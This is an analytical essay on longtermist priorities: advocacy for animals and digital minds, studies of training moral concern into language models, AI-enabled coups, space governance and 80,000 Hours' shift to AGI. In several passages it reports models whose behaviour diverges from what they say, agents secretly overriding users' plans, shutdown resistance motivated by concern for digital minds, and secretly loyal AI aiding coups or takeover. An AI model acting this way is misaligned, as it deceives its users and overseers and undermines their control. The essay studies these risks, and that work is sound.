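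He also thinks the work is neglected and will probably remain so. Nearly everyone with power has a selfish reason to avoid extinction and to want AI that obeys them, but few have a selfish reason to protect a digital mind. AI companies now pay for alignment research themselves, which fits his forecast. But a problem can attract a lot of money and still be far from solved, so this funding alone doesn't show that the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

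### What the claim about AI changes

If the AI transition settles the long-run future, values will affect that future only if the people who direct AI hold them, or the AI systems themselves have them, when the outcome becomes fixed. If most people come to care about fish fifty years later, the change may come too late to have any lasting effect.

Gloor also warned in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that human values may not affect an AI's goals at all if researchers can't work out how to give it the values they intend. He concluded that raising awareness may do the most good among groups likely to control those goals. He suggested promoting concern for the suffering of "weird" minds and opposition to speciesism, which is discrimination based on species.

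Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that AI follows the values of the people who direct it, and that the future is 20 per cent as good as it could be if it does and worthless if it doesn't. Raising the probability by one percentage point adds 0.002 of the best feasible value, and raising the quality of the future by one point adds 0.005. On these numbers, Anthis is right unless a point of quality is more than 2.5 times as hard to gain as a point of probability. As in MacAskill's model, each kind of work makes the other more valuable, so they compete only for additional funding.

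Moral concern could reach AI systems through public opinion, which changes the laws developers have to follow. This is slow, but it also helps animals alive now, because voters who care about hens may ban cages. It has already had a small effect on AI rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risk to non-human welfare as a systemic risk, according to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026). But the code doesn't require any particular test.

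A faster way is to persuade the developers, who are few. But every other movement can lobby them too, and it is doubtful whether they should have so much say. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay about building aligned AGI, accepts that a few people may have to prevent a catastrophe because nobody else is ready to, but argues that a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. Developers can't avoid the choice entirely, since a model that ignores animals also reflects a decision about them, but they can at least publish what they decide. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes the welfare of non-human beings in a long list of values for the models to weigh. The list does not specify how much weight each value gets when they conflict.

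Advocates can also work on AI systems directly by writing training documents and tests for developers to use. They don't have to wait for a law or work at an AI company to do this.

### The dispute over spreading values

Tomasik argued in 2013 that spreading one's values often does more good than preventing extinction, even for people who want humanity to settle space. His example was a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, an idea most people find boring or repellent. Let P be the chance that people settle space and s the share of influence over the future held by people who want this outcome. Raising P by a fraction x gains x × P × s, and raising s by a fraction y gains y × P × s, so the comparison depends only on x and y. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with a budget of several million dollars would be lucky to achieve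 an x of 0.1 per cent but might achieve a y of 1 to 10 per cent, which would make spreading values 10 to 100 times as valuable as preventing extinction.

The result depends on s being small. If 50 million of the 500 million people competing to shape the future already agreed, 50,000 converts would raise s by only 0.1 per cent. The result also depends on other futures being almost worthless. If s is one in 100,000 and an ordinary future is worth one ten-thousandth as much as the ideal one, preventing extinction becomes 11 times as valuable as the simple formula implies. That would make it slightly more valuable than advocacy that raised support by 1 per cent, although Tomasik thought such a small movement could grow much faster. He also noted that s is the share of support in the far future, which may fall back no matter how many people join today.

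The best-known reply is Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He thought it far-fetched that anyone could change values over the long run, but his main objection was that success would not be particularly desirable. People with much longer to reflect may reach better views than any campaigner holds now, so helping them reflect may be better than promoting today's conclusions. Contests over values are also largely zero-sum, because one group's gain in influence is another's loss.

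The second problem would arise if, for example, ten groups with different values each had to choose between spending their budget on advocacy and spending it on alignment. Advocacy gains a group one unit of influence at the others' expense, while alignment is worth half a unit to every group. Each group does better by choosing advocacy, whatever the others do. But if all ten choose it, their gains cancel out, whereas if all ten fund alignment, each gains five units. Tomasik later added a note to his essay saying that he had come to find this kind of reasoning more persuasive than his own. He still defended advocacy that uses arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, because nobody has reason to resent that.

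Neither of Christiano's points fully answers Anthis. A compromise among people with power leaves out animals and digital minds unless one of the parties cares about them. Long reflection needs time, which a fast transition might not allow, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to expect only limited agreement even with enough time. The objections count against campaigns that try to fix one detailed moral theory in place, but much less against showing people evidence that fish feel pain.

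Advocates may not need to convert anyone fully. *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (Tobias Baumann, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) suggests that fairly little concern for suffering might be enough to prevent much of it. For instance, managers who cared only slightly might pay 1 per cent of their company's profits to prevent its digital workers from suffering, but they might not pay half.

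### How current models treat animals

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models object to common uses of animals. They used one model to write 1,003 first-person statements, such as a remark about how durable buffalo-hide boots are, and had three people check them. They then asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86 per cent of the statements speciesist but only 34 per cent wrong. The models condemned the use of animals for fur in 49 per cent of cases and for meat in 28 per cent, roughly in line with Western custom.

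A low score is not clearly a fault, because many thoughtful people would not call a remark about boots wrong. The comparisons between models and people are more informative. Models agreed slightly less than people with openly speciesist claims, but more often chose to save one human over several animals. When a dilemma described an animal as more capable than a human, models tended to favour the animal. The researchers tentatively suggest that models weigh mental capacity rather than species. If so, a very simple digital mind might get little protection from these models.

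A model's statements may also differ from its actions. Brazilek and colleagues had ten models act as travel agents that book trips without asking further questions. In one case, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof. The researchers wrote 13 such cases, varied the prices, ratings and order, and scored 156 choices per model.

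| Model | Avoided animal exploitation, neutral instructions | Same, working for an ethical travel brand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.7% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| Random choice | 65% | 65% |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest under neutral instructions, and the two lowest scorers avoided exploitation only 19 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as Opus, scored between 23 and 40 per cent. A company's published values therefore do not ensure that its models act on them.

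The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the request, so a good agent with no view about animals would often choose it. These scores therefore don't show that the models prefer cruelty, and nobody has yet tested human travel agents on the same cases. The instructions for the ethical brand said that the company favoured experiences that are good for people, animals and places, without saying which to book, and this raised the scores by an average of 48 percentage points. That increase is stronger evidence than the scores themselves. The models evidently have enough information to avoid harming animals, but often don't do so unless someone tells them that it matters.

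The results also suggest that public opinion can influence AI systems without any law. The models avoided an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare. They avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent. The correlation across the 13 cases was 0.58, and the share of discussion about welfare predicted the models' choices better than the total amount did. Thirteen cases are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern is consistent with models learning about particular controversies from their training text rather than learning a general principle about animals. If so, campaigners who expose one cruel attraction might change how AI systems treat that attraction but have very little effect on how they treat others.

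### Whether trained concern lasts

Advocates have also tried to train moral concern into AI models. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,500 synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals to good results, and another copy on questions about animals with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions of moral reasoning about animals. To see whether the effect would last, they gave both copies ordinary training in following instructions, unrelated to animals, and tested them again.

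| Ordinary training examples added | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, though they contained about 27 times as much relevant text. After training on 5,000 ordinary examples, the advantage had almost disappeared. A developer would use far more ordinary training than that, but could also use far more documents, so the experiment can't show how a large model would turn out.

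It did give some evidence that concern can spread to beings the training documents never mention. The model trained on animal documents also became more compassionate towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference persisted after further training. Anthis would need a similar effect for digital minds, which people find harder to recognise as beings that might suffer.

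In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used larger models and a clearer conflict between principle and profit. They invented a job in which a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. They trained one model on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

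They repeated the second stage but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who tested the model only by talking to it would have missed the change.

Training for profit was fragile too. When the researchers trained a model on documents about profit and then added 2 per cent of examples that favoured the charter, its profit-seeking choices fell from 92 to 46 per cent. The result shows how easily later training can override earlier training, not that ethical principles are uniquely weak. The charter also had two rules that the second stage never demonstrated. Even when every example in that stage favoured the charter, the model followed those two rules only 53 per cent of the time, compared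 with 19 per cent for a model that had never read about the charter. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that concern for chickens will extend to digital minds, because nobody can yet demonstrate how to treat such minds well.

Newer versions don't necessarily improve. In the tests by Jotautaitė and colleagues, three successive Claude Sonnet models judged 30, 19 and 21 per cent of the statements to be wrong, and Gemini models became less critical with each version. If each new version kept 80 per cent of an effect, about a tenth would remain after ten versions. Developers could avoid this loss by repeating the training and testing each version before release. The concern would then depend on people at the company continuing to choose it, and a new owner or chief executive could decide to stop.

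### Competition

AI companies will probably keep concern for animals in their models if it costs them little. They will lose customers if a coding assistant lectures users about animal welfare, but training a model to care about animals doesn't have to cause this. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to give animal suffering real weight when animals were relevant. When they asked it to set up a software project, it gave a normal technical answer and did not mention animals.

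Concern is harder to keep when it is expensive. Baines and colleagues varied the extra cost of the ship that the charter favoured. As that cost rose, the model given no profit-favouring examples stuck to the charter, but the model given a few abandoned it increasingly often. Ordinary commercial training could easily include such examples, because companies reward models for getting customers what they asked for at a good price. Competition would therefore put the most pressure on concern for the beings that are most profitable to exploit, which might include digital workers.

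A treaty or a dominant institution could end this competitive pressure. If competition continues, a law that binds all developers would help more than persuading the most sympathetic developer, because that developer could lose its market to one that exploits digital minds.

### How it could backfire

An AI system with partly right values could be worse than an indifferent one. Gloor imagines a system that wants many sentient minds to exist but misjudges how happy they are, or doesn't care. It might fill space with miserable beings, whereas a system with no interest in minds might build only machines that feel nothing. So the exact concern a developer trains in matters a great deal, and "care about sentient beings" is too vague to specify it.

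Even good values can lead a system to act without permission. In the travel test, an agent got full marks for booking the flamenco show instead of the bullfight, and nobody checked whether it told the user why. Most people would mind if an assistant secretly changed their plans. Training models to override people for the sake of animals may also train them to override people for other reasons. The danger is greater when a system is trained to care about digital minds, because if it counts its own copies among them, it has a moral reason to resist being switched off.

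Brazilek and Tidmarsh's training documents presented compassion as something that leads to better results, and some cited invented research in which AI systems naturally developed empathy. A model might learn from this to value compassion only for its results, and drop it when it doesn't help. More capable models might also recognise the research as fake. A government or industry that wanted AI to ignore animals could use the same method and produce documents saying it should. Models that already behave fairly humanely may be easier to make less humane than more humane.

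Some of these risks are smaller if a system only tells users about likely harm to animals and suggests alternatives that cost little. People can reject its advice, and developers can correct the system if it turns out to be wrong. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in their compassionate model's scores on tests of power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. That is mildly reassuring, but the model was small and could only answer questions, not take actions.

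## Political institutions and the settlement of space

If people rule through AI, they can retrain it whenever they like, so the long-run future depends on who those people are and what rules they must follow.

### Rulers who no longer need help

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to carry out orders. If a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or warning somebody, the chance that nobody does is 0.6 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a plot of ten. Real plotters have better odds, since people tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. But a thousand copies of one AI model would usually all make the same choice, so a plotter who controlled the model would have nobody else to persuade.

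*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), describes how AI could help a leader or small group seize power. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, and could hide that loyalty from the army or ministry using them. A small group could also keep for itself the AI that is best at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup requires someone to plot it, so there are particular acts that lawmakers can forbid.

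The main safeguards are rules requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, tests for hidden loyalties, and security strict enough to limit even senior executives' access. Armed forces could also buy AI from several developers. If each of three systems had an independent 20 per cent chance of secretly serving a plotter, the chance that all three did would be 0.8 per cent. One intruder who got into all three developers would defeat this protection, so it works best alongside oversight by more than one branch of government.

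People disagree about how easily a chief executive could carry out such a plot. In the online discussion of *On owning galaxies*, an essay about property after superintelligence, one commenter argued that it would be very hard. In the commenter's view, the executive would have to replace the alignment staff with people who were both loyal and highly skilled, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. The commenter compared the executive to a hospital director who wants the staff to poison patients he dislikes. Others replied that the executive could divide the plan into steps that each looked harmless. For example, he could keep the right to update the document that sets out how the models should behave, and change it at the last moment.

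The hospital comparison is persuasive while people do most of the alignment work. As AI systems take over that work, fewer people have to stay quiet.

A plotter who uses AI to seize a country might also lose it to the AI if the system is misaligned. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that the plotter has to trust the AI with the power to carry out the coup and can't easily have people supervise it. Preventing human coups may therefore also remove one route to an AI takeover.

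### What ordinary reform is worth

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) makes a hopeful case for existing institutions. It argues that Marx was wrong about industrial society because he could not foresee how liberal countries would adapt. Property rights and freedom of contract produced growth, and democratic governments then built welfare states for the people whom growth would have left behind. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have planned the shift from coal mining to jobs such as ultrasound technician. This is a reason to protect the institutions that allow such adaptation and to be wary of designing solutions in advance.

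But industrial workers had bargaining power that AI might remove. Liberal institutions also collapsed in several industrial countries between the world wars. The historical record is a good reason to defend these institutions, but it is weak evidence that they will adapt without help.

Voting reform has lasting value only if elections still decide something after the AI transition. A law that limits how governments or companies may use AI could make that more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the future is worth 0.5 times as much as the best feasible future if power stays divided, and 0.1 times as much if one group takes it all. Let s be the probability that power stays divided. A voting reform that raises the value of a future with divided power from 0.5 to 0.51 adds 0.01 × s. An AI law that raises s by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 0.004.

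| Chance that power stays divided | Value of the voting reform | Value of the law on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 40% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.008 | 0.004 |

So the voting reform can be the better choice for someone fairly confident that democracy will survive, but it is probably harder to achieve than a ban on secretly loyal AI. MacAskill notes that researchers have known of better voting methods for decades and that almost no major institution uses them, because a new method changes who holds power. The ban may meet less resistance, at least until somebody powerful relies on such AI.

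The two kinds of reform also depend on each other. A ban needs inspectors to detect violations, courts to punish them and a government that obeys the courts. Developers could train models to follow the law even when a government ignores its judges, but those models would also follow bad laws passed by a parliament that a would-be dictator controls. Work on courts and elections is therefore more important if it can strengthen them before the transition.

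MacAskill also gives an argument against dividing power. A good future might require getting five separate questions right, such as the treatment of digital minds and the ownership of space. If a different group decides each question, with a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five go well is about 17 per cent. A single ruler with a 50 per cent chance of getting all five right would do better, despite being worse on each question.

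However, an even chance is too optimistic, given the sort of person who tends to win absolute power. MacAskill adds that people are bad judges of whether they would use power well, and that trying to take a larger share of it provokes resistance from everyone else. He prefers arrangements that divide power and let people with different moral views argue and bargain.

### Bargains between great powers

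A government that expects to lose everything if a rival builds superintelligence first has a strong reason to rush. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise to share the benefits and respect China's sovereignty. A guaranteed 80 per cent share is better than an 80 per cent chance of winning everything. The expected share is the same, but the race carries a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing, and the last fifth of an enormous fortune is worth much less than the first.

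The winner could break its promise once nobody could punish it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tries to deal with this through inspection. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the scenario, chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would take part in the auditing. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If there were 20 million, 300,000 would still be missing. The plan is a recommendation with no legal force.

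Diplomats and inspectors who already know and trust one another will matter a great deal if anything like this is to work. Better relations also make war less likely whether or not AI progresses quickly, so the case for improving them does not depend on the argument about AI.

A bargain between two governments would still leave most people without a say. MacAskill would like other democracies to gain bargaining power through the chip supply chain, which has essential parts in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. He also suggests that a group of countries could build AGI together. Either step could start an arms race if rivals saw it as hostile.

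### Industry around the sun

A careful balance of power on Earth might not last if one country or company got far ahead in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured even a thousandth of that would have about a million times Earth's sunlight, enough to outgrow everyone else without a war.

The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm of solar collectors, like the one Armstrong and Sandberg imagined. AI would let machines mine asteroids without a crew, and if the machines could also build copies of themselves, the industry would grow exponentially. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space strategy, suggests that construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and would take 20 to 60 years. It calculates that a rival who began four years late might have to invest 80 times as much to catch up ($40 billion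 instead of $500 million). In the discussion, the author called the construction time a subjective opinion.

A reader pointed out that the result depends on how quickly the industry doubles. The table uses the reader's example of an industry that grows from a million tonnes of machinery to roughly the mass of Mercury, which takes about 46.5 doublings.

| Time to double | Time to reach the mass of Mercury | Size advantage from a one-year head start |
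|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.9 years | 4,096 times |
| 6 months | 23 years | 4 times |
| 1 year | 47 years | 2 times |
| 5 years | 233 years | 1.15 times |

The advantage in the last column is permanent only if the leader can protect it. Once the leader runs out of material or sunlight, a rival that is still growing can catch up. To prevent this, the leader would have to claim the asteroids first, destroy the rival's machines, or build collectors closer to the sun that shade the rival's. Rules about claims and attacks could therefore matter even if nobody can slow the growth.

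Other readers doubted that space would decide much. One said that we are about as able to build factories in space as a medieval blacksmith was to run a modern gigafactory, and that closing the gap quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep secret. Another argued that any country with self-copying machines would also use them on Earth, and that its rivals would respond within a year. A third suspected that growth on Earth alone could give one side a decisive lead before anyone built a swarm.

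Current progress in space is a poor guide to how fast such an industry would grow. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram fell from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Yet the next American crewed Moon landing is not due until early 2028, according to the Belfer Center's *New space race*. Launch costs would matter mostly at the start, because self-copying machines would use material already in space. Nobody has built such machines, so the first row of the table is a possibility that physics may allow, not a forecast.

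### Why first owners might keep the stars

MacAskill's argument that first owners could keep their star systems depends on those systems being easy to defend. Owners might later sell or give some away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on who first owned what. Staking early claims would take few resources with Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying probes. Forethought adds that a probe could carry an AGI and build a radio telescope on arrival to receive instructions from home.

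Distance would help defenders. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so defenders could have a very long time to prepare for an attack. But this advantage might not last, since castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found better weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the political scientist Forrest Morgan's judgement that attacking satellites is currently easier than defending them. This is weak evidence about other stars, because satellites follow predictable paths a few minutes' flight from their attackers, but it does show that space does not always favour defence.

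### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or by any other means. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and 110 other countries have ratified the treaty, which binds them in international law. Governments are also responsible for what their companies do in space.

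The treaty does not say whether a company owns the ore it digs out of an asteroid. A 2015 American law gives US companies the right to extract such resources, and the Stimson Center notes that several governments have passed such laws. Defenders of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. The comparison works well for a few tonnes of metal but badly for a whole asteroid, since taking one apart would leave nothing for anyone else to use. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States drew up with its partners, also accept extraction but are not legally binding.

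The law is equally unclear about how much sunlight one owner may collect. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that current law would allow someone to seize power with a Dyson swarm, and notes that NASA's Parker Solar Probe already gathers solar energy in orbit around the sun without legal trouble. One probe is a very weak precedent for a swarm, but nobody has set a legal limit between the two, and any country that disliked a future ruling could leave the treaty with a year's notice.

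### Rules before a rush

MacAskill would first delay large-scale claims to space resources. Countries could ban some uses of these resources, or require international approval for them. They might agree more readily to a conditional rule that took effect only if AI progress suddenly accelerated, or once the space economy reached 1 per cent of Earth's. Governments would need to settle the details in advance, because such a trigger might leave little time to act. If Earth's economy stayed the same size and the space economy doubled every month, the space economy would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's to equal size in less than seven months.

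He also suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that allows travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. Few people would object today, because hardly anyone expects such journeys soon. He considers this lack of interest an opportunity, since a few experts in space law could greatly influence the defaults that countries later start from.

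He also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A modern example is Intelsat, set up to build the first global communications satellite network. Its members signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

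A law that expires after twenty years could last far too long if AI caused a century's worth of change in the first five. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of computation. People would have to agree on how to measure the computation, and a country with secret data centres could cheat.

An expiry date can also favour the strongest power. If the major powers ban claims on other stars for 20 years and one of them becomes much stronger than the rest in that time, it can refuse to renew the ban, and the stars then go to whoever reaches them first. One remedy would be to make the claims expire instead of the ban, so that owners would need the others' permission to keep a star system. This would help only if the others could still take the system back.

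### Rules made too early

The Epilogue to *AI 2040* illustrates how an early rule could go wrong. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply to the scenario, objects to letting people sell the claims they receive to distant resources, because the richest people when AGI arrived could then buy whole galaxies. A person with a thousand galaxies could also have about a thousand times as much energy for staying alive as a person with one. People who expected this division would have reason to get rich quickly and to oppose any safety measure that slowed them down.

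The author compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply. One alternative is to forbid any sale of the claims. Another is to give out only the nearest 1,000 light years now and let later generations allocate each further shell. The scenario's supplement suggests something similar, releasing 10 per cent of resources at once, 10 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after a millennium. A reader noticed that people could win later rounds by making copies of themselves. This flaw is a good argument for holding several rounds, because people could fix the rules before the next one.

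Delay would not solve the problem of enforcement, since a court on Earth could not stop a crime in another galaxy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard, able to overpower anyone in the new colony. The guard would prevent people from seizing others' territory, causing suffering on an astronomical scale or using any technology that could destroy the universe. It would also stop the colonists from sending out probes without a copy of the guard. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

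The proposal would itself lock in a set of rules, as its authors admit, and they want long reflection before anyone settles on a final version. A fault in the guards would be just as hard to correct. If every guard shared one design with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, there would be a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. With 100 independent designs, each with the same risk, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 63 per cent, but most colonies would be safe from that flaw unless it let somebody destroy the rest.

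The authors would probably oppose their own plan without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. They also suggest that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Colonists could still create terrible suffering after that, but a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to others.

### Whether later powers would obey

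All these rules assume that whoever holds power later will respect them. *On owning galaxies* considers it naive to think that property rights would survive superintelligence, and *Dos Capital* asks why anyone would respect them on the scale of galaxies when they are not secure even on Earth. A misaligned AI that had taken over would have no reason to honour a treaty between the governments it had replaced.

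The commenter who thought a company coup would be hard gave the best reason to expect more continuity. Companies already train AI to follow written instructions, which include obeying the law. If this training keeps working, politicians and firms will ask their AI systems for advice on how to act within the existing order, and nobody will have much time to replace that order. Property and treaties could then survive because AI systems were trained to respect them.

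Early space rules are therefore most useful in a fairly narrow set of futures, in which alignment succeeds and no one is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Preventing coups makes those futures more likely and protects people alive now, so it deserves money and effort more than drafting property law for space does. But a few lawyers could draft that law at little cost while others work on preventing coups.

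## From the argument to priorities: 80,000 Hours and others

People who accept the argument about AI still have to decide what to do with their time and money. 80,000 Hours gives free careers advice to people who want to do good, and is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and careful reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. In March 2025 the organization announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. Some of its readers thought this was a mistake, even though they agreed that AI was probably the most pressing problem.

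### What 80,000 Hours decided

80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons for the shift: AGI might arrive much sooner than most of the organization's staff had expected five years earlier, laws and norms about AI are still forming and so can be influenced, and 80,000 Hours was in a good position to help more people influence them. The organization had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, so the main change was in how much attention other problems would get.

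80,000 Hours expected to publish no new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI, and to do little or no research on careers in other causes. Its old articles would stay online but be displayed less prominently, and its job board would still list jobs in other causes if they met a higher standard. About 80 per cent of podcast episodes would be about AI, up from about 40 per cent over the previous two years.

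Staff would choose topics by how much the work would help AI go better, rather than how closely it related to AI, so pandemics that AI makes more likely stayed on the list. 80,000 Hours (2025) suggested that somebody else might start a new organisation for careers in the rest of biosecurity or in nuclear security. It is hard to decide which work to exclude, because a pandemic unrelated to AI could still ruin the chance of a good AI transition. The job board's staff used a broader standard and counted biosecurity and nuclear security as relevant.

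By May 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) described its focus as AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and AI-enabled biological risks. It considers these the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin", but says its priorities would change if it stopped believing that.

80,000 Hours has mostly reported results about its own reach. In a review published in September 2025, it said that people had already spent more than twice as many hours on its material that year as in all of 2024, mainly because of videos. One video about *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the review was more positive than a fuller one would have been. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports a survey of 91 employers that found about 181 new placements through the job board, along with more weak applicants than in 2024. These figures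 don't show how many of those people would have found similar work anyway, or whether the AI transition is now likely to go better.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint was about the loss of a general introduction to doing good. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59 per cent said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other influence. In the online discussion of the 80,000 Hours announcement, a commenter called Rocky argued that newer and smaller groups could not soon match the reputation and search rankings it had built over thirteen years, and would have preferred a separate organisation for AI under another name. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run a student group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice.

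A narrower site might even lead fewer people into AI work. Romain Barbe, who translated the organisation's career guide into French, found its site while looking for a career that would do good, and was quite sure he would have skipped one about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and the largest share of his donations in the past year went to AI.

Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the general career guide would remain a central part of the site, and that the site had not reflected how urgent the staff thought AI was. His colleague Arden Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink. She hoped to reach new people, such as older readers who respond to urgency, and thought that careers differ so much in impact that a smaller audience could still do more good. For example, a site that lost 40 per cent of its readers but doubled the share who go into AI would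 send 20 per cent more people into AI, though probably fewer into other fields. Visits to the website fell in late 2025, but the organisation attributes this mainly to a cut in marketing, so the fall is weak evidence about the effect of the change in focus.

Other critics worried about the dependence on short timelines. Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI levelled off at an impressive but not transformative stage. Koehler answered that slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having said what the staff believed. David Mathers objected to the use of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus as evidence for AGI by 2030, because an AI system could meet its conditions by passing some tests and assembling a model car, without being able to replace an office worker.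 Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre stand-in for AGI, but said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved.

The commenter untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader focus if the forecasts failed, for instance if investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models had not passed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it would look for signs that its plan was going wrong, but had set a fairly high bar for changing course. Its announcement named no sum, test or date.

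Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" on its website with "AGI within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept its strategy, which is reasonable because a delay of a few years hardly weakens the case for working on AI and gives new recruits longer to become useful. But it had not set a threshold in advance for changing strategy, so a series of such delays could each look too small to justify a change.

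### Where the next person does most good

The decision to work on AI depends on marginal value, the difference made by one more person or dollar, as well as on the forecasts. The most important problem is the one whose full solution would do the most good, but a person choosing a career will not solve the whole problem.

Marginal value usually falls as a field grows, because the first people take the most promising projects. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people on a problem solves the same share of it. The value of one more person is then proportional to

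importance × tractability × personal fit ÷ number of people already working on it.

Tractability here means the share of a problem that each doubling of effort solves, and personal fit means how productive this person would be compared with a typical recruit. Suppose AI is ten times as important as another problem that is equally tractable and has 200 people working on it.

| People already working on AI | Value of the next person on AI, compared with the other problem |
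|---|---|
| 500 | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 2 times |
| 2,000 | equal |
| 4,000 | half |
| 8,000 | a quarter |

Once 4,000 people work on AI, a typical newcomer does twice as much good on the other problem, even though AI is ten times as important. If AI were twice as tractable, a newcomer would do equal good on either problem when 4,000 people worked on AI, instead of 2,000. Personal fit can matter just as much. With 1,000 people on AI, most newcomers should choose AI, but someone who would be three times as productive on the other problem should choose the other problem.

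The accounts of 80,000 Hours show how much average and marginal costs can differ. In 2024 it spent $10.38 million and people spent 578,733 hours on its material, an average of about $18 per hour. Compared with 2022, it spent $3.72 million more and gained 132,778 hours, or about $28 per extra hour. These figures cover the whole organisation's spending, including advice calls and projects that produced results later, such as the videos, so $28 overstates the cost of an extra hour of attention. The marginal figure is still more useful than the average to a donor deciding whether to give more.

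Real fields don't always follow the simple formula. A new field can have rising returns for a while, because early researchers are more productive once they have colleagues, employers and training courses. AI also includes many fields, and the next person may do far more good in a neglected one than in a crowded one.

80,000 Hours does take crowding into account. It says that only a few thousand people work on making advanced AI go well, while millions work on conventional social issues. That is a strong reason to prefer AI to a crowded cause, but a weaker one to prefer it to another neglected cause. For example, according to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026), Wild Animal Initiative's latest grants for research on wild animals came to $727,658 for 13 projects. A few million dollars more would transform a field of that size, although it is uncertain who would use the results (see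 the section on farmed animals).

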